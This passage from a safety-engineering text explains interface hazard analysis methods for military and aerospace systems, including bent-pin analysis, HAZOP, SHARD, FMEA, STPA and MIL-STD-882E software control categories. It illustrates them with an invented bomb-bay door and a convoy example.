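| A | X | – | X | X | – | X |
| B | | X | X | X | X | X |
| C | | | – | X | X | X |
| D | | | | X | – | X |
| E | | | | | X | X |
| F | | | | | | X |

Six pins make 15 pairs, of which 11 can touch. Adding the six shorts from a pin to the case gives 17 possible shorts to examine. Most of them blow a fuse, corrupt a signal or prevent a release. But a short between pins A and B can put 28 volts on the release pin. The rack would then drop the store without a command from the stores computer or any check on the doors.

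Which pin bends also matters, and the half-grid does not show this. Suppose the pins are on the rack's half of the connector and the sockets are on the computer's half. If B bends onto A, A still draws 28 volts from its socket and passes them to B, and the store falls. If A bends onto B, A misses its socket, no power enters the rack through it, and nothing falls. Making A a stiff 8-gauge pin would not help, since B could still bend onto it.

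Swapping the release command with the spare does help, because it moves the command to F, whose neighbours are the two returns and the spare. No single bent pin can then connect it to the power on A. The swap is easy to make while the connector is still a drawing, but it doesn't remove the hazard in the cable, where five wires run together and the power wire can chafe against the release wire. The designer could put a grounded shield around the release wire or run it in a separate cable.

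Bent-pin analysis is still current practice. *Bent Pin Analysis* (McDonough, 2022) applies it to fuzes, the devices that set off a weapon, where smaller designs pack the pins closer together. The aim is to keep a bent pin from advancing the arming sequence, and the work includes choosing which connections to analyse and which pin each will use. The 1977 standard does not require matrices for shorts caused by foreign material, an omission analysts should not copy without thought. A metal shaving in the connector could join A to F whatever the distance between them.

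### What neither tool records

Even a carefully prepared N-squared diagram and set of ICDs can omit important interfaces. The most obvious are couplings between unconnected parts, such as heat, vibration and radio interference. An ICD can specify limits for all of these, but people usually write one only after recognising that two parts affect each other. SAMSO STD 68-8B has the analyst list, for each major component, the temperature, shock, vibration, radio interference and other conditions that would make it fail. The list includes conditions that nothing in the same subsystem could produce, because a source may appear once the whole system is assembled.

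An integrator can compare those limits with what every other element gives off, going through the grid again for each form of energy. This still checks only pairs of elements. If a computer that can tolerate 70°C sits in a bay at 45°C, and each of two neighbouring units warms it by 15°C, either unit alone would bring it to a safe 60°C, but both together would bring it to 75°C.

*Differences of meaning* can remain even when an ICD is precise. The ICD for the doors and the stores computer may specify the wire, the voltage and the bit, with 1 for "open". But the door maker may take "open" to mean that the door has passed 80 degrees, while the software firm takes it to mean that the store has a clear path. A test of the link would still show every bit arriving correctly. Lalli and colleagues include definitions of data elements in a software ICD, but a definition helps only if it covers the point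 on which the two sides differ. An analyst can look for such differences by asking each side separately to describe in plain words what the receiver may conclude from each value.

*Degraded states* are a problem because a grid shows only one configuration at a time. With low hydraulic pressure, the doors may move slowly or stop halfway, which a one-bit report cannot represent. During maintenance, a test set may supply signals that normally come from the mission computer. Lalli and colleagues distinguish interfaces that stay the same for life, like those of an interplanetary probe, from those that change, like those of a growing lunar base, which needs a set of ICDs for each configuration. An aircraft is closer to the lunar base because its interfaces also change. SAMSO STD 68-8B requires analysts to consider each component failure in every operating mode. The same rule would suit the grid,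 with separate versions for start-up, normal flight, maintenance and the loss of each major element.

*Links that appear after signature* can be missed partly because teams do not always update the interface documents. NASA's current handbook expects interfaces to be added and changed as the design develops. An entry in NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) attributes problems integrating and testing the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft to interface documents that were out of date or incomplete. Lalli and colleagues' change procedure covers new interfaces as well as altered ones, but it starts only when somebody submits a request. A technician who plugs a laptop into a maintenance port to collect door data may not think of it as a new interface, and so may not submit one. If the laptop can also write to the port, the grid needs a new row and column. Analysts are more likely to find such a link if they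 periodically redraw the grid from the equipment as it stands, including its cables, and compare it with the signed version.

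## Working out what can go wrong at an interface

For each flow on the list, an analyst works out how it could depart from what the designers intended, then traces the consequences of each departure. MIL-STD-882E provides some basic terms for these departures. Tasks 202 and 208 between them mention commands that are inadvertent, missing, mistimed or of the wrong magnitude, and functions performed out of time or out of sequence. But the Department of Defense prescribes no procedure for working through them, so analysts must take one from elsewhere.

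In the 1990s, British defence engineers worked on two procedures that suit interfaces well because they start from what passes between components. Both use *guide words*, prompts such as "omitted" or "late" that the analyst applies to each flow in turn.

### From chemical pipes to data links

The older procedure is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI developed it in the mid-1960s to check designs for new plants, according to Pumfrey's doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (University of York, 1999). A team of about six people picks a pipe on the plant diagram, lists the properties of the flow, such as pressure and temperature, and applies guide words to each: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, reverse. For example, the team might trace "more flow" into a settling tank to a control valve that somebody bypassed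 by mistake, see that the tank could overflow, and recommend a high-level alarm. A deviation counts as a safety problem only if it has a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. For every other deviation, the team records why the design is acceptable.

BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of an international guide, calls deviations "triggering devices" for the team's imagination. It lets teams study data and software as well as materials, and adds guide words for clock time and for order or sequence. The current edition is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

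HAZOP entered British defence work in the mid-1990s, when a draft of Def Stan 00-56 named it as a technique that the Ministry of Defence could require. There was little guidance on using it for electronics, so the ministry convened a panel from the military and related industries, whose work led to Def Stan 00-58. The first part, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996), was for contractors who chose HAZOP as part of their hazard analysis under Def Stan 00-56. The second part, *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), gave detailed guidance. Both parts are now out of use, the second since December 2004.

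In outline, a study of an electronic system goes like this:

1. The team chooses a drawing of the design that shows the flows.
2. For each flow, it lists the attributes that could deviate, such as value and timing. These take the place of pressure and temperature.
3. It applies the guide words to each attribute and sets aside combinations that have no meaning.
4. It looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for any protection that the design already has.
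5. It records its conclusions, recommends changes and gives somebody the job of following them up.

### The SHARD method

Pumfrey developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a variant for computer systems, mostly between 1994 and 1996 and largely through trials with British Aerospace. SHARD treats each transmission of data as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. Its five guide words correspond closely to the American list.

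| SHARD guide word | Deviation | Nearest wording in MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The communication never happens | Missing command, loss of function |
| Commission | An unexpected communication happens | Inadvertent command |
| Early | It happens too soon, by the clock or relative to another event | Wrong timing, out of time |
| Late | It happens too late, by the clock or relative to another event | Wrong timing, out of time |
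| Value | The data is wrong | Wrong magnitude |

There is no guide word for "out of sequence". If messages A, B, C and D arrive in the order A, B, D, C, the analyst can record the error as C arriving late relative to D or as a combination of omission and commission. Pumfrey came to prefer the combination for complicated exchanges because it can describe any corrupted sequence, including some that timing alone can't describe.

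An earlier version of SHARD had six guide words because it divided wrong values into obvious errors, which the receiver could detect, and subtle ones, which it could not. A trial team found this confusing because members could not always tell whether they were discussing errors that some check could catch in principle or errors that the proposed design would catch. A later trial also showed that omissions and timing errors can be just as hard to detect. The final method therefore has a single guide word for value, and analysts consider detection separately for every deviation. The worked example below keeps the older split because the two kinds of wrong value need different safeguards.

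Before applying guide words, the analyst describes how the flow should behave, including during start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and checks that this intended behaviour is safe.

SHARD also works backwards from a system's outputs to its inputs, whereas Def Stan 00-58 recommended the opposite. A computer can cause harm only through its outputs, so a flow that contributes only to harmless outputs needs little attention. In the bay-door example, the analyst would start with the release command to the rack and record the consequences of a wrong command before reaching the position report from the doors.

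The analyst looks for three kinds of cause. *Primary* causes lie in the flow itself or its source, such as a broken wire or a coding error in the door controller. *Secondary* causes come from elsewhere, such as a power failure or a bad sensor reading that reaches the controller. *Command* causes are wrong instructions to a working source, as when the controller's operating system runs the reporting task too late.

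### The position report, worked through

The flow is the one-bit report (1 means "open") that the bay doors send to the stores computer every 0.5 seconds. If the reports stop, the computer doesn't wait for a new one and keeps using the last one it received. The causes and safeguards in the table are invented.

| Guide word and deviation | Cause | Effect on stores computer | Detection | Mishap | Safeguard |
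|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: reports stop after an "open" | Door controller crashes | Keeps using the last "open" | Easy, but this design has no check for overdue reports | Store hits a closed door | Block release when a report is overdue |
| Commission: an extra "open" arrives | Door controller restarts and repeats a stored position | Replaces a true "not open" with "open" | Possible, because the report is off schedule | Store hits a closed door | After a restart, read the sensor before reporting |
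| Early: "open" arrives before the doors have opened | Software reports "open" when the motor starts | Commands release while the doors are moving | Possible, by comparison with the normal opening time | Store hits an opening door | Report from a switch at the end of the door's travel |
| Late: "not open" arrives after a closing door has entered the store's path | Reports are 0.5 seconds apart | Commands release on an out-of-date "open" | None, because the report is well formed and on schedule | Store hits a closing door | Lock the doors open during release |
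| Subtly wrong value: "open" while the doors are closed | Sensor sticks at 1 | Commands release | None with a single sensor | Store hits a closed door | Add a second, independent sensor |
| Obviously wrong value | Not applicable | – | – | – | – |

A guide word can suggest more than one deviation. If the reports stop after a "not open", the computer blocks every release, and the pilot may be unable to drop a store in an emergency. The analyst should also consider the loss of a single report, which would double the gap between reports to one second. A closing door could then be in the way for up to 0.7 seconds, instead of 0.2, while the computer still recorded it as open. SHARD therefore requires a description of each deviation as well as the guide word.

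The last row is empty because a one-bit report has no invalid values. Under SHARD, analysts should write "N/A" in such cases rather than skip the guide word. Here the entry reveals a weakness in the design, because the computer can't reject any value as invalid. Suppose the doors had one switch for "fully open" and another for "fully closed", and reported both. Doors can't be fully open and fully closed at once, so the computer could reject a report with both switches on.

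An analyst who thinks of a change to the design should record it as a recommendation and continue to analyse the design as it stands. Pumfrey learned this in a trial on a car braking system, where two researchers continued their analysis as if the designers had already made the recommended changes. The resulting drafts contradicted one another and matched no version of the design.

### Wrong data that looks right

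The late report and the subtly wrong value are the hardest deviations in the table to handle. Both would pass the checks a receiver can make on whether a message is correctly formatted, in range and on schedule.

Pumfrey's example of a car's speed sensor shows how detection depends on the size of an error. The sensor counts the teeth on a turning wheel, and an automatic gearbox uses the result to choose a gear. If the signal disappears while the engine is working hard, the software calculates a speed of zero and can detect a fault from the mismatch. If electrical noise adds false counts, the calculated speed is too high and the gearbox may choose too high a gear. Comparing the speed with the engine load would reveal the error only if the noise were extreme.

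A late report is different because it was true when the doors sent it, so checking the value more carefully would not help. The obvious remedy is to timestamp each report and have the computer reject any older than some limit. The earlier calculation for the reporting interval applies here, with the age limit in place of the interval. If the limit were 0.1 seconds and the reports still came every 0.5 seconds, the computer would have to refuse or delay four in five release requests made at random times. No age limit would protect against a store that falls too slowly, which is why the table recommends a lock.

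The analyst may also fail to count the report as late, because it is late only relative to the movement of the door. BSI defines design intent as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour". The system meets the specification, which is a report every 0.5 seconds, but it does not achieve the desired behaviour, which is that the computer releases a store only when the doors are out of the way. Pumfrey tells analysts to judge safety against the intent of the system, because the specification may itself be wrong. Guide words can therefore expose a hazard in which nothing has failed, but an analyst who treats the specification as the intent will probably miss it.

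### From a table row to a hazard log entry

The five completed rows of the table describe five causes of the same hazard, so they belong in one entry in the hazard log. The entry might look like this if the analyst started from the "late" row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | BAY-01 |
| Hazard | The rack can release a store while a door is in its path |
| Interface | Position report, from doors to stores computer |
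| Operating state | In flight, doors closing |
| Causal factor | The computer treats a report up to 0.5 seconds old as current, but a closing door enters the path in 0.3 seconds |
| Other causal factors | See the rows for omission, commission, early and subtly wrong value |
| Mishap | Store hits door, with possible loss of aircraft and pilot |
| Initial risk | 1D (Serious), over the life of one aircraft |
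| Existing protection | None |
| Recommended safeguard | Lock the doors open from acceptance of a release request until the store has gone |
| Target risk | 1E (Medium), once every causal factor has a safeguard |
| New hazard to assess | A store that sticks on the rack leaves the doors open for landing |
| Evidence needed | Ground test with commands to close the doors throughout a release |
| Action | Integrator, with the door maker and the software firm |
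| Status | Open |

The lock protects only against doors starting to close during a release. If the sensor sticks at 1 while the doors are closed, the computer will still accept a release request, and the lock won't protect the aircraft. The hazard should therefore stay open in the log after the engineers fit the lock, until they have dealt with the other causes too.

### Starting from component failures instead

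Many engineers would begin with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) describes a military version. The analyst divides the system into items, lists the ways each can fail, traces the effects of each failure on the item, the next level up and the whole system, and then classifies the failure by severity. The standard does not apply to software.

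FMEA would deal with the stuck door sensor at least as well as guide words do, because it starts from the known ways that type of component fails. Pumfrey applied both *functional failure analysis* and FMEA to the car's speed sensor. Functional failure analysis has only three prompts: function not provided, provided when not required, and provided incorrectly. It produced the rather vague finding that inaccurate speed data would have an unpredictable effect on the gearbox. The FMEA was more specific. It found that a noisy signal could make the gearbox choose too high a gear and stall the engine, while a missing signal could make it choose too low a gear and lock the wheels.

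But an FMEA of the bay doors would probably have no row for the timing fault. MIL-STD-1629A requires the contractor to define failure for each output in terms of performance and allowable limits. A report every 0.5 seconds is within its limits, so no item has failed. An analyst could add "report too old" as a failure mode, but only after comparing the report's age with the speed of the door, which would already have revealed the hazard.

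This criticism does not apply to every method that engineers call FMEA. Pumfrey cites a bibliography of around 50 FMEA procedures and standards, and the car industry uses the name for a method much like functional failure analysis. Component-based FMEA is most useful later in a project, as a check on the actual parts. Guide words are more useful early on, while the designers can still change the requirements. Both methods examine one deviation at a time, so hazards involving several systems acting together may need an analysis of the whole control loop.

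### How well the methods work, and for whom

Pumfrey's trials give some idea of how much guide-word analysis finds and how much work it takes.

| System | Analysts | Amount of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control on a frigate | Pumfrey and two engineers | About 70 entries | Mostly questions about an older, poorly documented design |
| Aircraft test and maintenance functions | Team of five | Seven flows in two days | Confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described |
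| Car braking | Two researchers | 73 deviations on nine flows, about 300 hours | Substantial flaws in the original design |
| Missile launch interlock on a frigate | Mainly two company engineers | One-day team meeting, then work as a pair | The meeting picked out weak points that the company already suspected |

Only the aircraft trial directly compared SHARD with another method. The company had already carried out functional failure analyses of the system. For the flows it covered, the SHARD team found every safety-related failure in those analyses, as well as the extra hazard. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the trial covered only seven flows, three of which were nearly the same. Some of the team had also worked on the earlier analyses and knew their conclusions.

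The evidence on cost is mixed. The aircraft team thought SHARD would be substantially more expensive than functional failure analysis, but a separate trial at British Aerospace Airbus found the costs broadly similar. The trial also revealed a problem that the project's developers had found only when they tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed, though Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figures. Pumfrey invented the method and took part in most of the trials.

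A fairer comparison would be hard to arrange, because people who use both methods carry ideas from one to the other, and with different people using each method, researchers cannot separate its effect from the users' skill. Researchers could plant errors in a small artificial design, but Pumfrey doubts that such examples reveal much about the subtle hazards in real projects. The trials therefore support using guide words but do not show what share of hazards people find with them.

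The trials do show how much the analysis depends on the people doing it. The aircraft team repeatedly faced questions that nobody present could answer, so it made assumptions, some of which proved wrong. Its leader, an outsider and the youngest member, had trouble controlling discussions between a reserved designer and a forceful user representative. In the braking trial, a researcher working alone ran out of ideas or got stuck in detail, and made much less progress per hour than the pair did together. Pumfrey concluded that a full team is worthwhile for the overall design, and that one or two analysts are enough for the details if they can consult others.

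Guidance from the MOD, the British defence ministry, lists the experience of operating staff as an advantage of HAZOP, but says other techniques may be more efficient for many marine hazards, depending partly on the team's experience and availability. The guidance is too optimistic in saying that a HAZOP "should identify all hazardous deviations from the design intent". Pumfrey expects guide words to miss some deviations that can really happen.

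The most important part of analyzing an interface is including people from both sides, because guide words cannot supply facts that only the missing side knows.

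## Hazards that arise only when several systems work together

Guide words work well for analysing a single flow when people from both ends take part. But when organisations connect systems that they run independently, harm can build up across several links, none of which looks dangerous by itself.

In an invented example, a drone watches a friendly convoy and reports its position to a ground station. The station passes the report to a command post, which passes it to an attack aircraft. Each of the three links can delay a report by up to 4 seconds. The convoy moves at 15 metres per second, so it covers 60 metres in that time. The planners allow a margin of 100 metres for out-of-date positions, so an analyst who checks any one link will find its delay acceptable. But a report that has crossed all three links can be 12 seconds old, and by then the convoy has moved 180 metres.

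The configuration can also change in service. If a slower relay with a 10-second delay replaces the link from the ground station to the command post, the worst case rises to 18 seconds and 270 metres. The aircraft's crew may never hear about the change. Each owner knows the delay on its own equipment, but nobody is responsible for adding them up.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, lists the conditions under which engineers can analyse parts separately and combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions in pairs. The convoy example does not meet the last condition.

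Leveson also argues that a "system of systems" needs no special concepts, because every system consists of smaller systems and the observer chooses where to draw the boundary. She is right about the logic, since adding up the convoy delays is no harder than the arithmetic for the bay doors, but she underrates the practical difficulty of getting the figures. An aircraft's integrator can demand them from its suppliers, whereas the owners of the drone, the command post and the aircraft may have no common superior who can.

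### Five kinds of emergent hazard

In *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Redmond (2007) argues that joining systems creates new ways for their existing mishaps to happen, but no new mishaps. This is because a mishap needs an unsafe release of energy, and joining systems adds no new source of it. For example, a destroyer on its own can fire a missile at the wrong place. If it takes its targets from a surveillance aircraft, an error on the aircraft can cause the same mishap.

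This lets analysts reuse the mishap lists from earlier work on each system. They should still check the lists, because someone who studied one system by itself may have left out a mishap that seemed impossible.

Redmond calls a hazard *emergent* if it does not belong to any single system, and describes five kinds.

| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A failure or partial performance in one system reaches another over a defined interface | A surveillance aircraft sends the wrong coordinates |
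| Proximity | One system affects another by some other route | Radio energy from a radar corrupts a neighbour's data |
| Resource | Systems need more of something than there is, or the same part of it | Too many drones share a radio band, and one loses its control link |
| Reconfiguration | The set of connected systems changes | One command centre puts an interceptor missile into maintenance mode, and another takes over without knowing and tries to launch it |
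| Interoperability | The receiver takes a message to mean something that the sender did not intend | One system measures bearings from true north and the other from magnetic north |

Redmond's "interface hazard" requires a failure or partial performance, so the term doesn't cover the convoy, where every link works as agreed. The closest match is an interoperability hazard, because the crew treat an old position as the current one.

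### The Naval Postgraduate School technique

Redmond's technique covers only the interface kind. Redmond, Michael and Shebalin (2008), in *Interface hazard analysis for system of systems*, presented it to a wider audience as compatible with existing safety processes. It has seven steps:

1. List every system that may take part.
2. For each pair of systems, record whether they can connect and how many of each can do so. Because the analyst records possible links instead of the links in use on a given day, one analysis can cover many configurations.
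3. Agree on guide words and on standard names for messages. If one team writes "Target Location" and another writes "Location of Target", the search will miss the connection.
4. Take each system by itself. Apply the guide words to its inputs, and record which bad inputs can cause a mishap or a bad output. Then list the bad outputs that the system's own failures can cause.
5. Start from each mishap and work backwards, matching one system's bad input to another's bad output until the chain reaches an internal failure. A computer can do this step.
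6. Rate the severity and probability of each chain.
7. Estimate the remaining risk, including the risk from chains that nobody examined.

The fourth step is the most useful because each system's owners can describe their system without knowing anything about the others. When a new system joins, only that system needs a new description.

Redmond tested the idea on a simplified model of the US ballistic missile defence system with 11 component systems, using a purpose-built program of about 5,500 lines. The program found 364 hazards. In one, a laser-carrying aircraft falsely reports a target, the command centre wrongly orders a sea-based radar to track it, and the radar's radiation injures people nearby. Redmond then added an imaginary sensor with one possible bad output, which required no changes to the other descriptions, and the program found 18 more hazards.

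The trial shows that a computer can assemble such chains, but not that they exist in the real system. Redmond derived the data from the general roles of the component systems, and the program searched only for a few simple patterns. Many of the 364 hazards were nearly identical.

Combinations of bad inputs are a bigger difficulty. With ten inputs and ten guide words, an analyst has 100 single deviations to consider. Deviations on two different inputs can combine in 4,500 ways, and deviations on three can combine in 120,000. Redmond gives 9,000 and 720,000, counting each combination once for every order of the inputs. Analysts have to judge these combinations by hand in the fourth step, before they can use the computer.

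The analyst uses a table to combine the probability levels of the links two at a time. In the thesis's example table, the order of combination can change the result, although Redmond assumes it doesn't. Suppose a chain has two Probable links and one Remote link. Combining the two Probable links first gives Occasional, and combining that with Remote gives Improbable. Combining one Probable link with the Remote link first gives Remote, and adding the other Probable link leaves it at Remote. For a Catastrophic mishap, MIL-STD-882E rates Improbable as a Medium risk and Remote as a Serious one.

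This also weakens Redmond's rule for when to stop searching. Under that rule, any chain beyond the fifth link is Improbable in tables where two Frequent links combine to something less than Frequent. Redmond offers two such tables, but if the analyst adds links one at a time, the rule holds in only one table. In the other, Remote combined with Frequent stays Remote, so adding more Frequent links never makes the chain Improbable. Numerical estimates would avoid the problem where they are available, although many improbable chains can still add up to a likely accident.

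The technique would probably miss the convoy hazard, because in the fourth step the analyst lists the bad outputs that a failure can cause, and a 4-second delay within agreed limits is not a failure. Redmond expected the other kinds of emergent hazard to need at least four more techniques, although one technique might cover more than one kind. A later method that Van Bossuyt helped develop deals with harmful flows that leave one system and start failures in others. It also covers how to choose the safeguards that give the best return.

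### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from how a system is controlled instead of how its parts fail. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the current state of the thing it controls. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong.

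Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, explain the method using a fictional system that launches interceptor missiles:

1. Review the hazards, and make sure that a safety constraint covers each one. Their example hazard is an inadvertent launch.
2. Draw the control structure, with the commands and feedback at every level from senior officials down to hardware. Interface documents help, but the analyst leaves out message details that have no bearing on control.
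3. For each command, ask whether it would be hazardous if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early, too late or out of order, or stopped it too soon.
4. For each hazardous case, find out whether it could happen in the actual design, and recommend a safeguard.

One command in the example is "fire enable", which the fire control computer sends so that the launch station will accept launch orders. If the command is missing or late, the station cannot launch or launches late, which matters for defence but doesn't cause an inadvertent launch. "Stopped too soon" doesn't apply to a single message. The command could still contribute to an inadvertent launch if the computer sends it wrongly, too early or out of order.

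The fourth step shows how the computer could send "fire enable" wrongly. The computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track, meaning an object it is following. Operators choose the rules that make a track inactive. If they switch off all the rules, old tracks stay active forever, and an accidental "weapons free" enables firing with no threat in the sky.

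The other way involves tests, in which a simulator replaces the missile. The launch station reports whether it is connected to simulators or to live missiles. For a short time after that connection changes, the fire control computer still has the old report and could send a test command to a live launcher. As in the bay-door fault, a computer acts on an out-of-date status report. No component fails in either case.

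STPA would also suit the convoy case. An attack command is unsafe when the convoy is inside the danger area, so the analyst would ask why the crew might believe it was outside. Answering that requires tracing the feedback from the convoy to the crew, which brings all three delays together. The analyst would still need somebody to supply the figure for each delay.

### STPA and missile defence

The fictional example came out of work at the US Missile Defense Agency, which was connecting systems that had been developed separately, including Aegis warships, early-warning satellites and ground-based interceptors. Each system had its own safety programme, but the agency also had to know the risk created by connecting them. It used a method based on STPA for an independent assessment late in development, when design changes were already difficult.

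Leveson's slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019) describe two people who did not know the system and spent five months studying inadvertent launch, shortly before deployment and field testing. According to the slides, they found so many ways it could happen that deployment was delayed by six months.

Pereira and colleagues report that the agency used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan safeguards for the rest. Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the missile defence system, so this is good evidence that the assessment was useful to the people in charge. But the account of the delay comes from the method's inventor. Pereira and colleagues also do not publish the real paths or the changes that followed, so outsiders cannot tell how many paths ran through interfaces or whether another method would have found them.

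### Searching simulations for accidents

Both Redmond's technique and STPA rely on people to think of the conditions that matter. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, point out that it is hard to know in advance which of a system's many measurable features affect its safety. They explored using machine learning to extract possible causes from simulation models, with a military system of systems as the case study.

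An analyst could apply the idea to the convoy as follows:

1. Build a simulation in which the drone, ground station, command post, aircraft and convoy each follow their own rules.
2. Run it thousands of times with different speeds, routes, delays and lost links.
3. For each run, record these conditions and whether a weapon landed too close to the convoy.
4. Have a learning algorithm look for conditions that separate the accidents from the safe runs. Here it might find that accidents happen when the total delay exceeds about 7 seconds and the convoy is moving at full speed.
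5. Check whether the pattern reflects a real cause or a quirk of the model.

Random simulation runs may seldom produce a rare accident, and a realistic simulation of air traffic control can be too large to explore easily. Researchers on ASHiCS, a later project at the University of York, investigated search algorithms that adjust such a simulation's settings to look for hazardous situations and then trace how each one develops.

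Simulation can expose a combination that nobody had imagined, but only if the model includes the behaviour that causes it. If the modellers assume that position reports arrive instantly, the simulation will not reveal the hazard caused by late reports. Simulation therefore works best after engineers have collected the facts about each interface.

### NASA's case for starting at the top

NASA calls the analysis of hazards that several systems cause or control *integrated hazard analysis*. In *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, Morris and Massie argue that engineers should do this analysis before using component-failure methods. They worked on Constellation, a later cancelled programme to return astronauts to the Moon.

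Morris and Massie object to starting with failure modes and effects analysis mainly because it assumes correct inputs, a suitable environment and no human error, which excludes most interface hazards. An engineer can complete such an analysis perfectly and still answer the wrong question. Morris and Massie consider this potentially worse than missing a hazard or overstating one, because it creates false confidence.

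The procedure concentrates on shared services such as power, cooling, data handling and software. The analyst lists the functions that must work, those that must not, and the safeguards for each. The analyst next traces every safeguard through the shared services to check that the safeguards are still independent of one another, then looks for single events that would defeat most of the safeguards at once and checks that the system can respond before harm occurs.

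Electrical power and software need particular attention because the software needs power to run and the power system uses software to detect and manage its faults. When power runs short, the system may switch off equipment to protect itself, so the analyst has to make sure that this doesn't disable several safeguards against the same hazard.

The same check is useful for the convoy. Suppose the aircraft's crew must also get spoken clearance from the command post before attacking. This second safeguard can fail at the same time as the first if the officer at the command post reads the convoy's position from the same delayed reports.

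Morris and Massie base their case on reasoning and on experience with the International Space Station and Constellation. They do not compare the hazards found by teams that worked from the top down with those found by teams that started with components.

### Cost, judgement and evidence

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they take a lot of effort. Hause, Kihlström and Fröberg (2023), in *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to perform hazard analysis*, call hazard analysis "laborious and expensive" even for a single system, and more complex still when systems collaborate. Redmond proposes automating the search. Leveson says that STPA takes fewer resources than the older methods, and that every study that measured resources found a saving of "orders of magnitude". One example in the same slides shows a substantial but much smaller saving. At the car-parts maker Valeo, a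 traditional analysis based on fault trees took three times the effort of STPA and found less.

Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Pereira and colleagues reply that with STPA the analyst at least knows what to ask about each command, whereas a fault tree, which works back from an accident to its causes, gives no guidance on which causes to include. This is a fair point about the third step, but in the fourth, the analysts in their example discovered the problem with active tracks only after interviewing the developers. No method removes this dependence altogether. Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, note that there is no deterministic way to find the full set of hazards for any system.

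Analysts may also struggle to know when to stop. Under STPA, the assessment is complete when the analyst has examined every command in the diagram. That gives managers a finite list to plan around, but it doesn't limit the number of possible causes behind each command, and the analyst will miss any command the diagram omits.

The evidence that STPA finds more hazards comes largely from comparisons that Leveson summarises in the slides. For one recalled medical device, a team of experts using a failure-based method took months or years and identified more than 70 causes of accidents. One person with less expertise used STPA for a few weeks and identified more than 175. However, a method can produce a higher count by dividing causes more finely, and the counts do not show which causes matter. In a comparison for the nuclear power industry, analysts applied five methods to a plant without knowing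 that it had already had an accident. Only STPA identified that accident. This is better evidence because the results could be checked against a known accident, although the comparison covers only one.

US Navy escort vessels with automatic positioning had collided twice during tests. Analysts used STPA and found scenarios that fault trees and failure modes analysis had missed, but an admiral rejected the findings. Within two months of entering service, one of the vessels hit a submarine in a way that the analysts had described. The case shows that STPA can find a real hazard that other methods miss, but the slides do not give the number of other scenarios on the analysts' list, so we cannot tell how many false alarms came with it.

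## Software that commands hazardous functions

Several of the hazards described so far end with a computer giving a command at the wrong moment. The stores computer commands the rack to release because of an old door report, and the fire control computer in Pereira and colleagues' example could send a test command to a live launcher. An analyst would normally rate the probability of such a hazard next, but nobody has a good way to do that for software. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense therefore rates software by how much control it has and how severe the mishap could be. This rating determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

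### Why software has no failure rate

According to paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E, the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers write most software for one application, so they cannot estimate its reliability as they would a relay's. A relay maker can run thousands of identical relays until they wear out and count the failures. Software does not wear out. An error in it has an effect only under particular conditions, and can recur whenever those conditions do.

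The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) gives the example of a Patriot missile battery that failed at Dhahran during the Gulf War. Its tracking and guidance software had been running for more than 100 hours, but the designers had planned and tested for at most 24. Even many successful 24-hour runs would have been poor evidence of how the software would behave after 100 hours.

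Testing cannot easily supply the missing number either. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a wrong release command is below one in a million per release, testers would need about three million realistic releases without a single wrong command. If the chance were exactly one in a million, a run that long would still have about a 5% chance of containing no wrong commands. A change to the software could force testers to start again. A target of one in a thousand needs only about 3,000 releases, so the standard's rejection of historical data is too sweeping where the target is modest and neither the software nor its use has changed. But few people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mishap that could destroy an aircraft.

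Under paragraph 4.4, analysts cannot assess software on severity and probability alone, but they still place the mishap as a whole in the ordinary risk matrix, which uses both. The software assessment provides evidence for that placement.

### The five control categories

The analyst lists the functions that matter for safety, usually with the functional hazard analysis of Task 208, and finds the software that performs each one. The analyst then assigns each function a *software control category*. The tests differ between software that commands equipment and software that informs people.

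| Category | Software that commands equipment | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Nothing can detect a problem and intervene in a planned, safe way before the mishap | – |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a problem and intervene | An operator must respond to the display at once, in a set way, and a fault or delay could let the mishap happen |
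| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | A separate "control entity" must complete the command, and each hazardous condition has redundant, independent protection | People use the information for critical decisions, and each hazardous condition has several redundant, independent protections |
| 4 Influential | – | An operator uses the information, but need not act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | The software has no control over hazardous equipment | The software neither provides nor carries safety-significant information |

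A program that only displays information can be in category 2, the same category as a program that fires a weapon with a safety device behind it. A program that only passes messages along does not qualify for category 5 if one of those messages is a release command, so an analyst cannot dismiss the software in a data link just because it makes no decisions.

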